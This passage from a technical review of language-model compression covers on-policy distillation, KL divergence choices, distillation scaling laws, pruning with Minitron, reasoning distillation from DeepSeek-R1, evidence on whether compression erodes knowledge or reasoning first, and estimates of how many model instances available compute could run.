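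Agarwal and colleagues tested on-policy distillation on T5, a family of Google language models, with a teacher of about 3 billion weights and students of 77 million to 800 million. The students had already trained on examples of each task. On average, on-policy distillation then produced 2.1 times the improvement of the older distillation methods on summarizing, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic problems.

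### Forward and reverse KL

A small student usually can't match its teacher exactly, so the way training measures the mismatch affects which errors remain. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, it has two versions:

Forward KL = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Reverse KL = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i)

Forward KL is large when the student rarely writes something the teacher often writes, and reverse KL is large when the student often writes something the teacher rarely would. Suppose the teacher gives two good tokens a probability of 0.495 each and a bad one 0.01, but the student is too limited to copy this and can only spread its probability evenly across all three or concentrate it on one.

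| Student | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads evenly | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Commits to one good token | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the first student, which writes the bad token a third of the time. Reverse KL favours the second, which almost never writes the bad token but has also nearly stopped writing one of the two good ones. *MiniLLM* (2023) argues for reverse KL on the grounds that correct text matters more than covering everything the teacher might write. Agarwal and colleagues found that reverse KL often gave better but less varied answers, and that the best choice depended on the task.

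The soft-target loss is equivalent to forward KL because the two differ only by a term the student can't change. Reverse KL is an average over text the student generates, so it naturally suits on-policy distillation, and *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) formalizes this pairing. But many comparisons changed the source of the text and the direction of the KL at the same time. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied them separately in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Forward KL worked well regardless of the text's source, while reverse KL did better with the student's text. The direction of the KL affected the results more clearly than the source of the text did.

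The student may not have to keep writing new text during training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) had each student write its answers once, before training, and then reused them. This beat full on-policy distillation in 14 of 17 pairs of teacher and student and took as little as an eleventh of the time. The paper suggests this is because, when the two models are poorly matched, the student's long answers drift so far from what the teacher would write that the teacher's scores become less useful.

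### A formula for the student's loss

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) asked how good a student will be, given its size, training data and teacher, as measured by its loss on new text (the logarithm of perplexity). The researchers, mostly at Apple, trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the students' size and data with the teachers fixed in one set of experiments, and varied the teachers with the students fixed in another. The students learned only from the teachers' full probabilities, at temperature 1.

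The teacher's size and training data turned out to matter only through its own loss, L_T. The formula for the student's loss is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

N_S is the number of weights in the student, D_S is the number of tokens it trains on, and L̃_S is the loss it would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data, and a student with unlimited size and data would reach its teacher's loss. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1 percent, even for models stronger than those used to fit it. At a loss of 2.3, that is about a 2 percent error in perplexity. But the formula doesn't predict which abilities a student will have, and the models tested were far smaller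 than today's leading ones.

Whether distillation is worth doing depends largely on whether the developer has to train the teacher and how many students share it. Suppose a developer wants a student with 1 billion weights, distilled on 100 billion tokens, and first has to train a teacher with 7 billion weights on 140 billion tokens. By the usual rough estimates (6 FLOP per weight and token for training, 2 for running), training the student takes 0.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, running the teacher over the student's data takes 1.4 × 10²¹, and training the teacher takes 5.9 × 10²¹. With the same total compute, the developer could instead train the student without a teacher on about 13 times as many tokens. If 20 students share the teacher and its stored outputs, the teacher adds only about 60 percent to the compute needed for each student.

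Busbridge and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their formula. Distillation beats ordinary training when a suitable teacher already exists or will serve many students. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always catches up, though larger students need more before it does. If a developer wants one student and has no teacher, ordinary training gives a better model for the money, but a company that runs a large model for its customers already has a teacher.

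### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Beyond some point, a better teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. The formula shows how this can happen. As the teacher improves, its loss, L_T, falls, which directly lowers the student's loss. But the term added to L_T grows, because a better teacher is harder for the student to imitate, and eventually this growth outweighs the fall in L_T. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the best teacher for a weak student is weaker than the best teacher for a strong one.

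*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) reduces this to the rule of thumb that the best teacher has about two and a half times as many weights as the student. The scaling-law study treats this rule as a special case, because the gap depends on how well each model learns as well as on size. Taken literally, the rule means that the best teacher for a student with 8 billion weights has 20 billion, far fewer than the roughly one trillion in the largest open models. But a larger teacher may still be useful, and some developers distil in stages, using the large model to train an intermediate one that then teaches the student.

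On-policy distillation has a similar problem. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in which weaker teachers helped quickly but their students soon stopped improving, while the strongest teacher was the least effective. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) propose that success requires the teacher and student to reason in similar ways and the teacher to have something new to offer. A larger model trained by the same recipe as the student may have nothing new to offer, even though it scores higher.

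### Pruning first, then distilling

Distillation can also repair the damage from structured pruning. The best-known example is Minitron, which Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia describe in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*.

The researchers started with Nemotron-4, a model with 15 billion weights. They ran 1,024 text samples through it and ranked its neurons, attention heads and internal channels by how strongly they responded. For whole layers, they measured how much each one changed its input, or how much perplexity rose without it. They then listed fewer than 20 ways to reach the target size, removed the lowest-ranked parts for each, and briefly trained every candidate. The best candidate then trained on 94 billion tokens with the original model as its teacher. The resulting model had 8 billion weights and could serve as the starting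 point for an even smaller one.

The inherited weights helped a lot. After a short round of distillation on 1.8 billion tokens, the best pruned network had a loss of 2.05, or a perplexity of about 8. A network that started from random weights had a loss of 3.95 after the same training, or a perplexity of about 52. The ranking of the candidates also changed during this round. It became clear only after retraining that removing layers did more damage than narrowing every layer.

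Nvidia's earlier 8-billion-weight model was trained on 3.8 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as the pruned model, and scored lower on most of the tests. The earlier model belonged to a previous generation with different training data, so pruning and distillation don't account for the whole difference. The 40-fold saving also leaves out the training of the original 15-billion-weight model. For a family of three models with 15, 8 and 4 billion weights, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the method reduces total training compute by a factor of 1.8.

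Nvidia's follow-up, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), applied the method to other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The method is still in use. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) produced a Polish-language model by pruning a larger one and retraining what was left with forward KL on the teacher's full probabilities, without using the correct next tokens.

### Reasoning in small models

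Long reasoning looked hard to distil because errors can build up over thousands of tokens. That expectation changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company first trained a large model to reason by reinforcement learning, without human examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, a program checked the final results, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the average for their group. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent while its answers grew much longer. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek therefore started again from the original model, training it first on thousands of readable examples and then in alternating rounds of reinforcement learning and training on written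 answers.

DeepSeek used R1's written answers, including the reasoning, to train several much smaller open models. Thinking Machines reports that, after training on 800,000 prompts, a student with 7 billion weights scored 55.5 percent on the AIME 2024 math exam and one with 14 billion scored 69.7 percent. A student with 8 billion weights, trained from a later version of R1, scored 86 percent. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token, so the 7-billion-weight student needs about 99 percent less memory and about four fifths less arithmetic.

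This is the strongest evidence that a small student can take over a large model's work, but it covers only a narrow range of tasks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each with a short numerical answer, so one problem changes the score by more than 3 percentage points. Thinking Machines also cites earlier research in which students copied their teacher's style and confidence but not its factual accuracy.

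On-policy distillation soon did even better. Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen3 family of open models, started with a student already trained on its teacher's answers and compared on-policy distillation with another way of improving it. The tests included GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
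| Teacher's written answers | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

The hours don't include training the teacher. Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment and raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student from 60 to 70 percent on AIME 2024 with about 77,000 prompts. It estimates that reaching the same score by training on more teacher-written answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, but it extrapolated that result instead of running the training. The teacher was the finished 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which worked slightly better as a teacher than the 32-billion-parameter one. Because the teacher and student were the same size, the experiment is good evidence that on-policy distillation takes little compute, but weak evidence about shrinking a model.

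Developers can use distillation to teach a model new skills without making it smaller, and much of the distillation in 2026 is of this kind. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the Chinese models MiMo and GLM-5 also use on-policy distillation. It describes self-distillation, in which the teacher is the student itself with extra help, such as a correct solution in its context. The popularity of distillation therefore doesn't prove that small models are replacing large ones.

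### Where the teacher's guidance fails

Armandpour and colleagues at Apple tested whether a teacher's scores push a student towards correct answers. They had Qwen3 students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights continue partly written answers many thousands of times per question. This showed how often each possible next token led to a correct result, and so which change to the student would help most at that point. They compared this ideal change with the one distillation would make, on a scale where 1 means the two point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposed.

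The average was about 0.03, but it varied greatly from token to token. Averages were between 0.028 and 0.058 on attempts that ended in a wrong answer, depending on the student and the test, but only between 0.001 and 0.012 on attempts that ended in a right answer, where the teacher's guidance was close to useless. Some disagreements between teacher and student were only about style, such as "four" or "4", but distillation corrects these too. For the smaller student, a copy of itself that was given a correct solution provided better guidance than models with 4 to 14 billion weights. The study measured the direction of the changes, not the students' accuracy after training.

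On-policy distillation also limits what a student can learn, because the size of the change for each token is proportional to the probability the student already gives it. The method can strengthen a line of reasoning the student sometimes tries, but it does little for one the student would almost never write. For this reason, Thinking Machines generally begins by training the student on suitable text, such as teacher-written answers, and then switches to on-policy distillation.

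In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried five kinds of on-policy distillation on Qwen3 and Phi-4 models, using only competition problems that the student was failing. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, but it rose by 4.6 points with training problems that were not mostly failures. In most of the cases where accuracy fell, the KL divergence between student and teacher also kept falling during training. The student was imitating its teacher more closely while getting worse at mathematics, so a developer who watched only the KL divergence would have thought that training was going well.

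This seems to contradict Apple's finding that guidance is better on wrong attempts, but the two studies used different kinds of problems. The Apple researchers compared successful and failed attempts at each question, using questions the student sometimes got right. Yang and colleagues used problems that were beyond the student. A teacher can probably guide a student back to a solution it sometimes finds by itself, but help much less when the student never finds one.

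That explanation is incomplete. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a teacher with extra reinforcement learning improved its students even when it could solve none of the training problems, while a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student didn't help even when it solved all of them. The choice of teacher may therefore matter more than whether the teacher can solve the problems, and a high test score is not a reliable way to choose one.

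## Which abilities are lost first

Most of the evidence for compression consists of average scores. An average can stay almost the same while many of the individual answers change, or while one ability collapses and another doesn't. Critics say that both happen, but they disagree about which abilities are lost first. Studies from 2023 found that compressed models lose facts early, but the 2026 comparison by von Rad and colleagues found that reasoning suffers more.

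### Rare and atypical images

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and removed 30 to 90 percent of the weights during training. They trained 30 networks at each level to separate the effect of this pruning from random variation between training runs. With half the weights removed, average accuracy fell only from 76.68 to 75.87 percent, but 170 classes did significantly better or worse than expected from the average change. With 90 percent removed, accuracy was 72.60 percent and 637 classes were affected. The losses were larger than the gains.

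At 30 percent pruning, 68 classes passed the researchers' significance threshold, but about 50 would pass by chance, so this result means little. From 50 percent upwards, the uneven effect across classes is hard to attribute to chance. Quantization to 8 bits did less of this kind of damage, and its most aggressive form affected 119 classes.

Hooker and colleagues then picked out the "sensitive" images, those that pruned and unpruned networks usually labelled differently. Even the unpruned networks got only about 40 percent of them right. In a study with 85 participants, 44 percent of the sensitive images required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9 percent of the other images. The researchers concluded that pruning mainly harms performance on rare and atypical cases. However, a fifth of the sensitive images had a wrong or inadequate label, so some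 of the apparent damage is only a change of answer on images that had no good label.

### How answers change while the score stays put

A flip is an answer that changes between right and wrong after compression. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted flips in Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They tried six kinds of quantization on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percent, but with every method except an 8-bit version of GPTQ, between about 5 and 13.6 percent of the answers flipped.

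Rounding a model's weights spoils some right answers and repairs about as many wrong ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, 4-bit quantization changed 5.0 percent of Llama 2 70B's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. The table below applies those rates to 1,000 questions, assuming that the original model got 600 right and that half of the changed wrong answers became right.

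| | Right after compression | Wrong after compression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong before | 26 | 374 | 400 |
| Total | 596 | 404 | 1,000 |

The score falls from 60.0 to 59.6 percent, although 56 answers flip between right and wrong. Another 27 change from one wrong option to another, which doesn't count as a flip.

Wrong answers change more often because the model was less sure of them. Llama 2 70B's top option led the runner-up by an average of 0.76 in probability when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding shifts all the probabilities slightly, which is enough to swap two options that were nearly level. Harder tests therefore produce more flips. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a related finding that 4-bit GPTQ lowers the probability models give to the true answer, mostly where they were already unsure.

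The same thing happens to individual tokens. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies. She measured how far the probabilities had moved using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

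If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the copy gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the total variation is 0.1. Averaged over a text, total variation was very close to the share of positions where the most likely token changed (the median ratio was 1.05), so an average of 0.05 means that the most likely token changes at about 5 percent of positions. Where the top two tokens had similar probabilities, compression narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it, much as random noise would.

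Some flips are improvements. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates the gains from the losses, because the distance between two models doesn't show which one answers better. Restarting the software or changing the batch size can also cause flips, and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes earlier work that counts only the flips above that background level. Still, a developer who wants to rely on tests of the original model has reason to care about flips in either direction.

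Tests with longer answers give some evidence that quantization does real harm. Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 scored out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 at 16 bits and between 6.80 and 7.02 at 4 bits, depending on the method. One 4-bit version ignored an instruction to begin a story with a given sentence, and listed a book from 1954 when the user had asked for books published after 1980. The researchers selected these examples. Some smaller models scored slightly higher after quantization, and the researchers attributed this to noise in GPT-4's scoring.

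### Knowledge scores hold up better than reasoning scores

Von Rad and colleagues designed their comparison of seven methods to show losses in particular abilities that an average score can hide. For each test, they divided the compressed model's score by the original model's, then averaged these ratios within each ability. The knowledge tests were all multiple choice. The reasoning tests were GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. They also tested whether models could answer questions in 14 languages and follow detailed instructions.

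| Model | Method | Knowledge retained (%) | Reasoning retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wanda, half the weights removed | 83.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SparseGPT, half removed | 85.5 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Minitron-Width, pruned and distilled | 95.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wanda, half the weights removed | 90.4 | 79.2 |
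| Qwen 2.5 7B | SparseGPT, half removed | 93.4 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AWQ, 4 bits | 99.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Low-Rank Clone, pruned and distilled | 91.9 | 57.3 |

Pruning with Wanda cut Llama's raw GSM8K score from 76.8 to 19.5 percent, while Qwen's fell only from 86.7 to 75.8. On the harder MATH-500, Qwen's score also fell sharply, from 75.6 to 42.6 percent. Qwen's stronger mathematics may have protected it on the easier test, since models change confident answers less often. That can't be the whole explanation, because distilled Qwen retained less reasoning ability than distilled Llama.

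The choice of calibration data explains part of the loss from pruning. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text with mathematics problems and science questions, the GSM8K score of the Llama model pruned with SparseGPT rose from 36.9 to 55 percent. The new calibration data came from the training sets of three of the tests, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning. The same change did little to improve the quantized models' reasoning and sharply lowered some of their other scores. The 4-bit Qwen model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, fell from 79.6 to 54.6 percent.

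Von Rad and colleagues suggest a Goodhart effect, in which a measure becomes less informative once people optimize for it. Researchers usually judge compression methods by perplexity and multiple-choice knowledge tests, so they have kept the methods that do well on those. The calibration result fits this explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from these choices rather than from reasoning being harder to preserve.

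### What the knowledge scores leave out

A model that has forgotten everything still gets about 25 percent on a four-option test by guessing. On GSM8K, where it has to write out a number, it gets roughly zero. Dividing one raw score by another therefore makes knowledge look sturdier than it is. Subtracting 25 points from both scores first gives a fairer comparison for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of the original score retained (%) | Wanda, half removed | GPTQ, 4 bits | Minitron-Width |
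|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, as reported | 66 | 100 | 94 |
| MMLU, above guessing | 43 | 100 | 91 |
| HellaSwag, above guessing | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| GSM8K | 25 | 93 | 67 |
| MATH-500 | 25 | 66 | 41 |

Reasoning falls furthest, but pruned Llama also loses much of its knowledge. On MMLU, which requires more factual knowledge than tests of everyday common sense such as HellaSwag, it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Its high average depends heavily on those common-sense tests. The evidence that knowledge survives is much stronger for 4-bit quantization and for Minitron, which was extensively retrained.

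The length of the answers matters too. Suppose a GSM8K problem takes ten steps, all equally reliable, and one mistake ruins the answer. The original model's score of 76.8 percent then implies 97.4 percent accuracy per step, and the pruned model's 19.5 percent implies 84.9 percent. Each step keeps 87 percent of its original reliability, close to the 84 percent retention reported for knowledge. This simplifies real reasoning, since models sometimes catch their own errors. But pruning may harm a single reasoning step no more than it harms recall of a single fact, and scores may fall further on long answers because more steps can go wrong.

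The number of layers left in the network may also matter. Minitron-Depth, made by removing half of Llama's layers, scored 60.9 percent on MMLU, almost the same as the original. But it scored only 30.0 percent on GSM8K, compared with 51.6 percent for Minitron-Width, which kept all the layers but made them narrower. Von Rad and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of depth itself, regardless of which layers are removed. Their supporting experiment is puzzling, though. Removing less than 10 percent of Llama's weights from one part of the network left only 10 to 21 percent of its reasoning score, which is worse than removing half the weights across the whole network.

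### Studies that found facts went first

The best evidence for the opposite order comes from Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights and compared two abilities, recalling facts from training and using information in the prompt. In the recall tests, the model got a trivia question alone. In the others, it also got a passage containing the answer. Some passages contained a made-up answer that contradicted what the model had learned in training, so it could give that answer only by using the passage.

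The researchers measured how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5 percent of its original value. The limit was 30 to 40 percent of weights for unaided recall, 50 to 60 percent for questions answered from a supplied passage, and 70 percent when the passage contained made-up answers. The models could also lose about 60 percent of their weights and still learn from examples in the prompt a simple rule for sorting numbers. Models that were smaller from the start, rather than pruned, showed the same pattern.

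Facts may be lost before reading ability because the network has to store separately each fact that it can't work out from others, such as who wrote a novel, whereas one general procedure works for reading any passage. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) tested this idea on small GPT-2 networks, training some on number sequences with a short underlying rule and others on random sequences. As quantization became more severe, the networks lost the random sequences much faster than the rule-based ones.

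The two studies tested copying a name from a passage and predicting the next number in a regular sequence, each of which takes a single step. Neither measured long written calculation, as von Rad and colleagues did, so that ability could still be more fragile than the other two.

*The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023) also supports the "facts first" view less clearly than critics sometimes assume. Namburi and colleagues found that stored knowledge declined rapidly once they pruned more than 50 percent of the weights, but they did not compare it with multi-step reasoning. They also pruned by weight size alone, which does more damage than SparseGPT. They tested their two chatbot models with yes-or-no and two-option questions, including two of the common-sense tests that von Rad and colleagues count as knowledge.

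Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, tested whether compressed models have lost the facts they fail to recall. They compared retraining the models with adding suitable prompts to the input. Prompts can't put lost facts back into the weights, yet they restored performance at least as well as retraining did. The researchers concluded that compression mostly leaves knowledge in the network but makes it harder to retrieve. If so, a compressed model's score on a recall test depends partly on how the questions are worded.

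### Where the disagreement comes from

The multiple-choice format could explain part of the conflict, because recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. It probably accounts for some of the apparent strength of pruned models, whose MMLU scores look much worse after a correction for guessing, but it doesn't explain the results for quantization. Dutta and colleagues also used TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself. On their larger models, only 2 to 4 percent of TriviaQA answers flipped, compared with 12 to 30 percent on GSM8K. Open recall was much more stable than reasoning, at least on fairly easy questions (the models got about 80 percent right).

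Compression may preserve common facts but lose rare ones. Hooker's image results and the random-sequence results both suggest this, and stable TriviaQA scores under quantization could hide losses among obscure facts. This is still a guess for large language models, because neither Jin and colleagues nor von Rad and colleagues sorted their questions by how often each fact appears in the training text.

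The compression method explains more. Jin and colleagues pruned their models, and pruning clearly damages recall in the 2026 results as well. Quantization to 4 bits, the more common choice in practice, leaves recall nearly intact and reduces reasoning modestly. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) supports this. It fits separate formulas for recalling facts, applying them and reasoning, and finds that reasoning is the most sensitive to the number of bits and recall to the calibration data.

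Much of the conflict between studies disappears when pruning and quantization are considered separately. Pruned models do worst on multi-step problems, and they lose recall before they lose the ability to use a supplied passage. 4-bit quantization barely affects recall and mainly harms hard reasoning. No study has measured all three abilities in the same models, so the order under pruning is inferred from different experiments.

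### Other languages, instructions and longer tasks

Von Rad and colleagues report that compression harms other languages more than English, but this is hard to judge because half of their multilingual score comes from a test of social bias. The score also includes questions in 14 languages from a test based on MMLU, but translated and shortened. On these questions, Llama at 4 bits with GPTQ kept 88 percent of its score, compared with all of its score on English MMLU. Minitron-Width kept 76 percent, compared with 94 percent in English. With Wanda the pattern reversed, at 73 percent for the 14 languages and 66 percent for English. The gaps were small on Qwen. The researchers also found no consistent extra loss in languages with little training text, although a simple version of the "rare things go first" theory would predict such a loss.

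The results for following instructions are less certain. GPTQ appears to lower Llama's score by about a tenth, but the original model satisfied only 28 percent of the test's 300 prompts, so the difference is nine prompts, well within the margin of error. Minitron-Width's drop to 45 percent of the original score is too large to be due to chance.

The comparison by von Rad and colleagues includes no results for agents, which use tools over many turns. One warning is that removing half of Kimi-K2's experts cut its score for multi-turn tool use by more than half but left its code-writing almost unchanged. Evidence on long documents is also thin. Jin and colleagues' findings about passages are encouraging, but the OPT and LLaMA models of that time could read only about 2,000 tokens at once. An agent with a context of 100,000 tokens has to find the relevant passage among many distractions, and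 may also be using a compressed cache.

### A test that would settle the order

A decisive test would measure recall, reading and reasoning with the same facts. Researchers could start with an open model whose training text is public, count how often each fact appears there, and ask about each fact in both open-ended and four-option multiple-choice questions. They could then write problems that use one, two, four or eight of those facts, and give each problem once with the facts in the prompt and once without. The original model would have to score about the same on every type of question. Otherwise, an ability might seem more easily lost only because its questions were harder.

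Jin and colleagues would be right about the order if a compressed model lost rare facts but could still solve eight-step problems when given the facts. Von Rad and colleagues would be right if the model could still state every fact but failed as the number of steps grew. If the loss per step were steady and equal to the loss per fact, that would mean compression damages both abilities equally and longer tasks only reveal more of the damage. Existing tests that mix the abilities can't separate these cases. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) used MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, so a wrong answer may mean a missing fact or a failed step.

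### Whether larger models lose the same things

Larger models generally lose less when compressed. In the Qwen3 family, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights kept only 6 to 25 percent of their GSM8K scores after pruning, and von Rad and colleagues generally found smaller losses in larger models, up to 70 billion weights. With 4-bit quantization, Llama 2 70B flipped 3 to 8 percent of its answers, fewer than smaller models usually did. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, tolerates compression that would ruin an 8-billion-weight model. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* reports that the 2.51-bit version of R1 had the best average score of all the compressed versions tested, including distilled students with 32 and 70 billion weights at full precision. That version takes up about 210 GB, compared with 140 GB for the 70-billion-weight student.

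Applying the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B to a frontier model would therefore be a mistake. The general pattern is more likely to carry over, because large models also make close decisions that small errors can change, and build long answers one token at a time. Outsiders can't check this on closed models without access to both the original and the compressed version.

Frontier models also take on much longer tasks. If a model gets 99.9 percent of steps right and every step has to succeed, it completes about 82 percent of 200-step tasks. If compression lowers its accuracy to 99.8 percent per step, it completes about 67 percent. A test with short answers would need thousands of questions to detect that 0.1-point difference per step. An agent that catches and fixes its mistakes would lose less, unless compression also makes it worse at catching them.

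## What many cheap copies can do that a few large ones cannot

A compressed or distilled model can be slightly less reliable at each step and still be worth using, because the money that pays for one large instance pays for several small ones. The small ones can work on separate tasks, or all try the same task when one success is enough. Whether this makes up for the lost reliability depends on how many copies there are, how long the task is, and whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

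### How many copies the hardware allows

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated how many human workers' output OpenAI could produce with its own hardware. They started from the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference, which could in principle do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day at 8-bit precision. They assumed that chips in real use reach between 5 and 30 percent of their maximum, which lowered the estimate to about 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

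GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably used 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, or 100 to 600 billion FLOP, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures led to a similar estimate of 20 trillion, based on about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each (16 trillion tokens), plus perhaps another quarter from business customers' own software. The median from combining both methods was 19 trillion.

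The weakest part of the calculation is converting tokens into an equivalent number of workers, which Epoch AI did in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens a day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. The second uses software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the estimate falls to between 2.4 and 24 million people.

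Combining the two methods gives a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older approach, which divides the available computation by a rough estimate of the human brain's (10¹⁵ FLOP per second), gives only about 100,000.

The number of workers here is a measure of output, not a count of running instances. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second, so at 100 tokens per second each, OpenAI would have about 2.2 million instances running at any moment. Each instance can work day and night, so it can equal more than one worker. The estimate covers only tasks that the model can already do.

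*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published later on the personal website 01.me, also estimates the number of "AI workers", but its figure of 6.8 million is for the whole world. At its rate of 57.6 million tokens per worker per month, they would produce about 13 trillion tokens a day, fewer than Epoch attributes to OpenAI alone. The two headline numbers are close mainly by coincidence.

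### What a cheaper token adds

The number of workers is the daily computation divided by the product of the FLOP per token and the daily tokens per worker. A student that needs a tenth of the FLOP per token would raise the number of workers from 7 million to 70 million. If it also needs three times as many tokens to do the same work, the number drops to 23 million.

This assumes that arithmetic sets the limit, but for agents the limit is often memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) accounts for both. It estimates how many tokens the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, both recent Nvidia designs, could have produced at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. These chips made up about 40 percent of the world's supply. The last column below divides the output by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch thought users would accept,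 which gives the largest possible number of instances.

| Tokens read and written per request | Output tokens per second | Instances at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Longer contexts reduce the count by a factor of 40. Compressing the weights recovers only a little of this, because each instance has its own key-value cache. If the weights make up a share w of everything the chips read from memory, and compression makes them k times smaller, output rises by a factor of

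1 / (1 − w + w/k)

as long as memory bandwidth is the limit. At 4 bits, Kimi K2.6's weights take 500 GB. By Epoch AI's figures, the cache takes about 0.28 GB per instance for a context of 8,500 tokens, and therefore about 4.2 GB for one of 128,000. With 100 instances and short contexts, the weights make up 95 percent of the reading, so storing them at 2 bits would raise output 1.9 times. With 500 instances and long contexts, they make up 19 percent and the gain is about 10 percent. Even weights that took up no memory at all would add only 24 percent. A smaller student can do better than a quantized original here, because it usually has a smaller cache as well.

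Epoch's figure for the longest contexts is probably too low for agents. Epoch assumes that every request is new, so the chips have to process all 128,000 tokens before generating any output, but an agent's software can keep the cache between turns. *AgentX InferenceXv3* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, multi-turn agent work now dominates inference traffic. In its benchmark of such work, more than 95 percent of the input is already in the cache.

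A count of agents also has to include how fast each one runs, because the same machines can serve more agents if each runs more slowly. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real programming sessions of up to 200 turns and adds agents until the hardware can no longer keep up. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the test does this at speeds of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second per agent.

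New hardware also adds copies. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If OpenAI kept pace, its 7 million workers would have grown to about 32 million in a year, even without compression.

### Increasing returns

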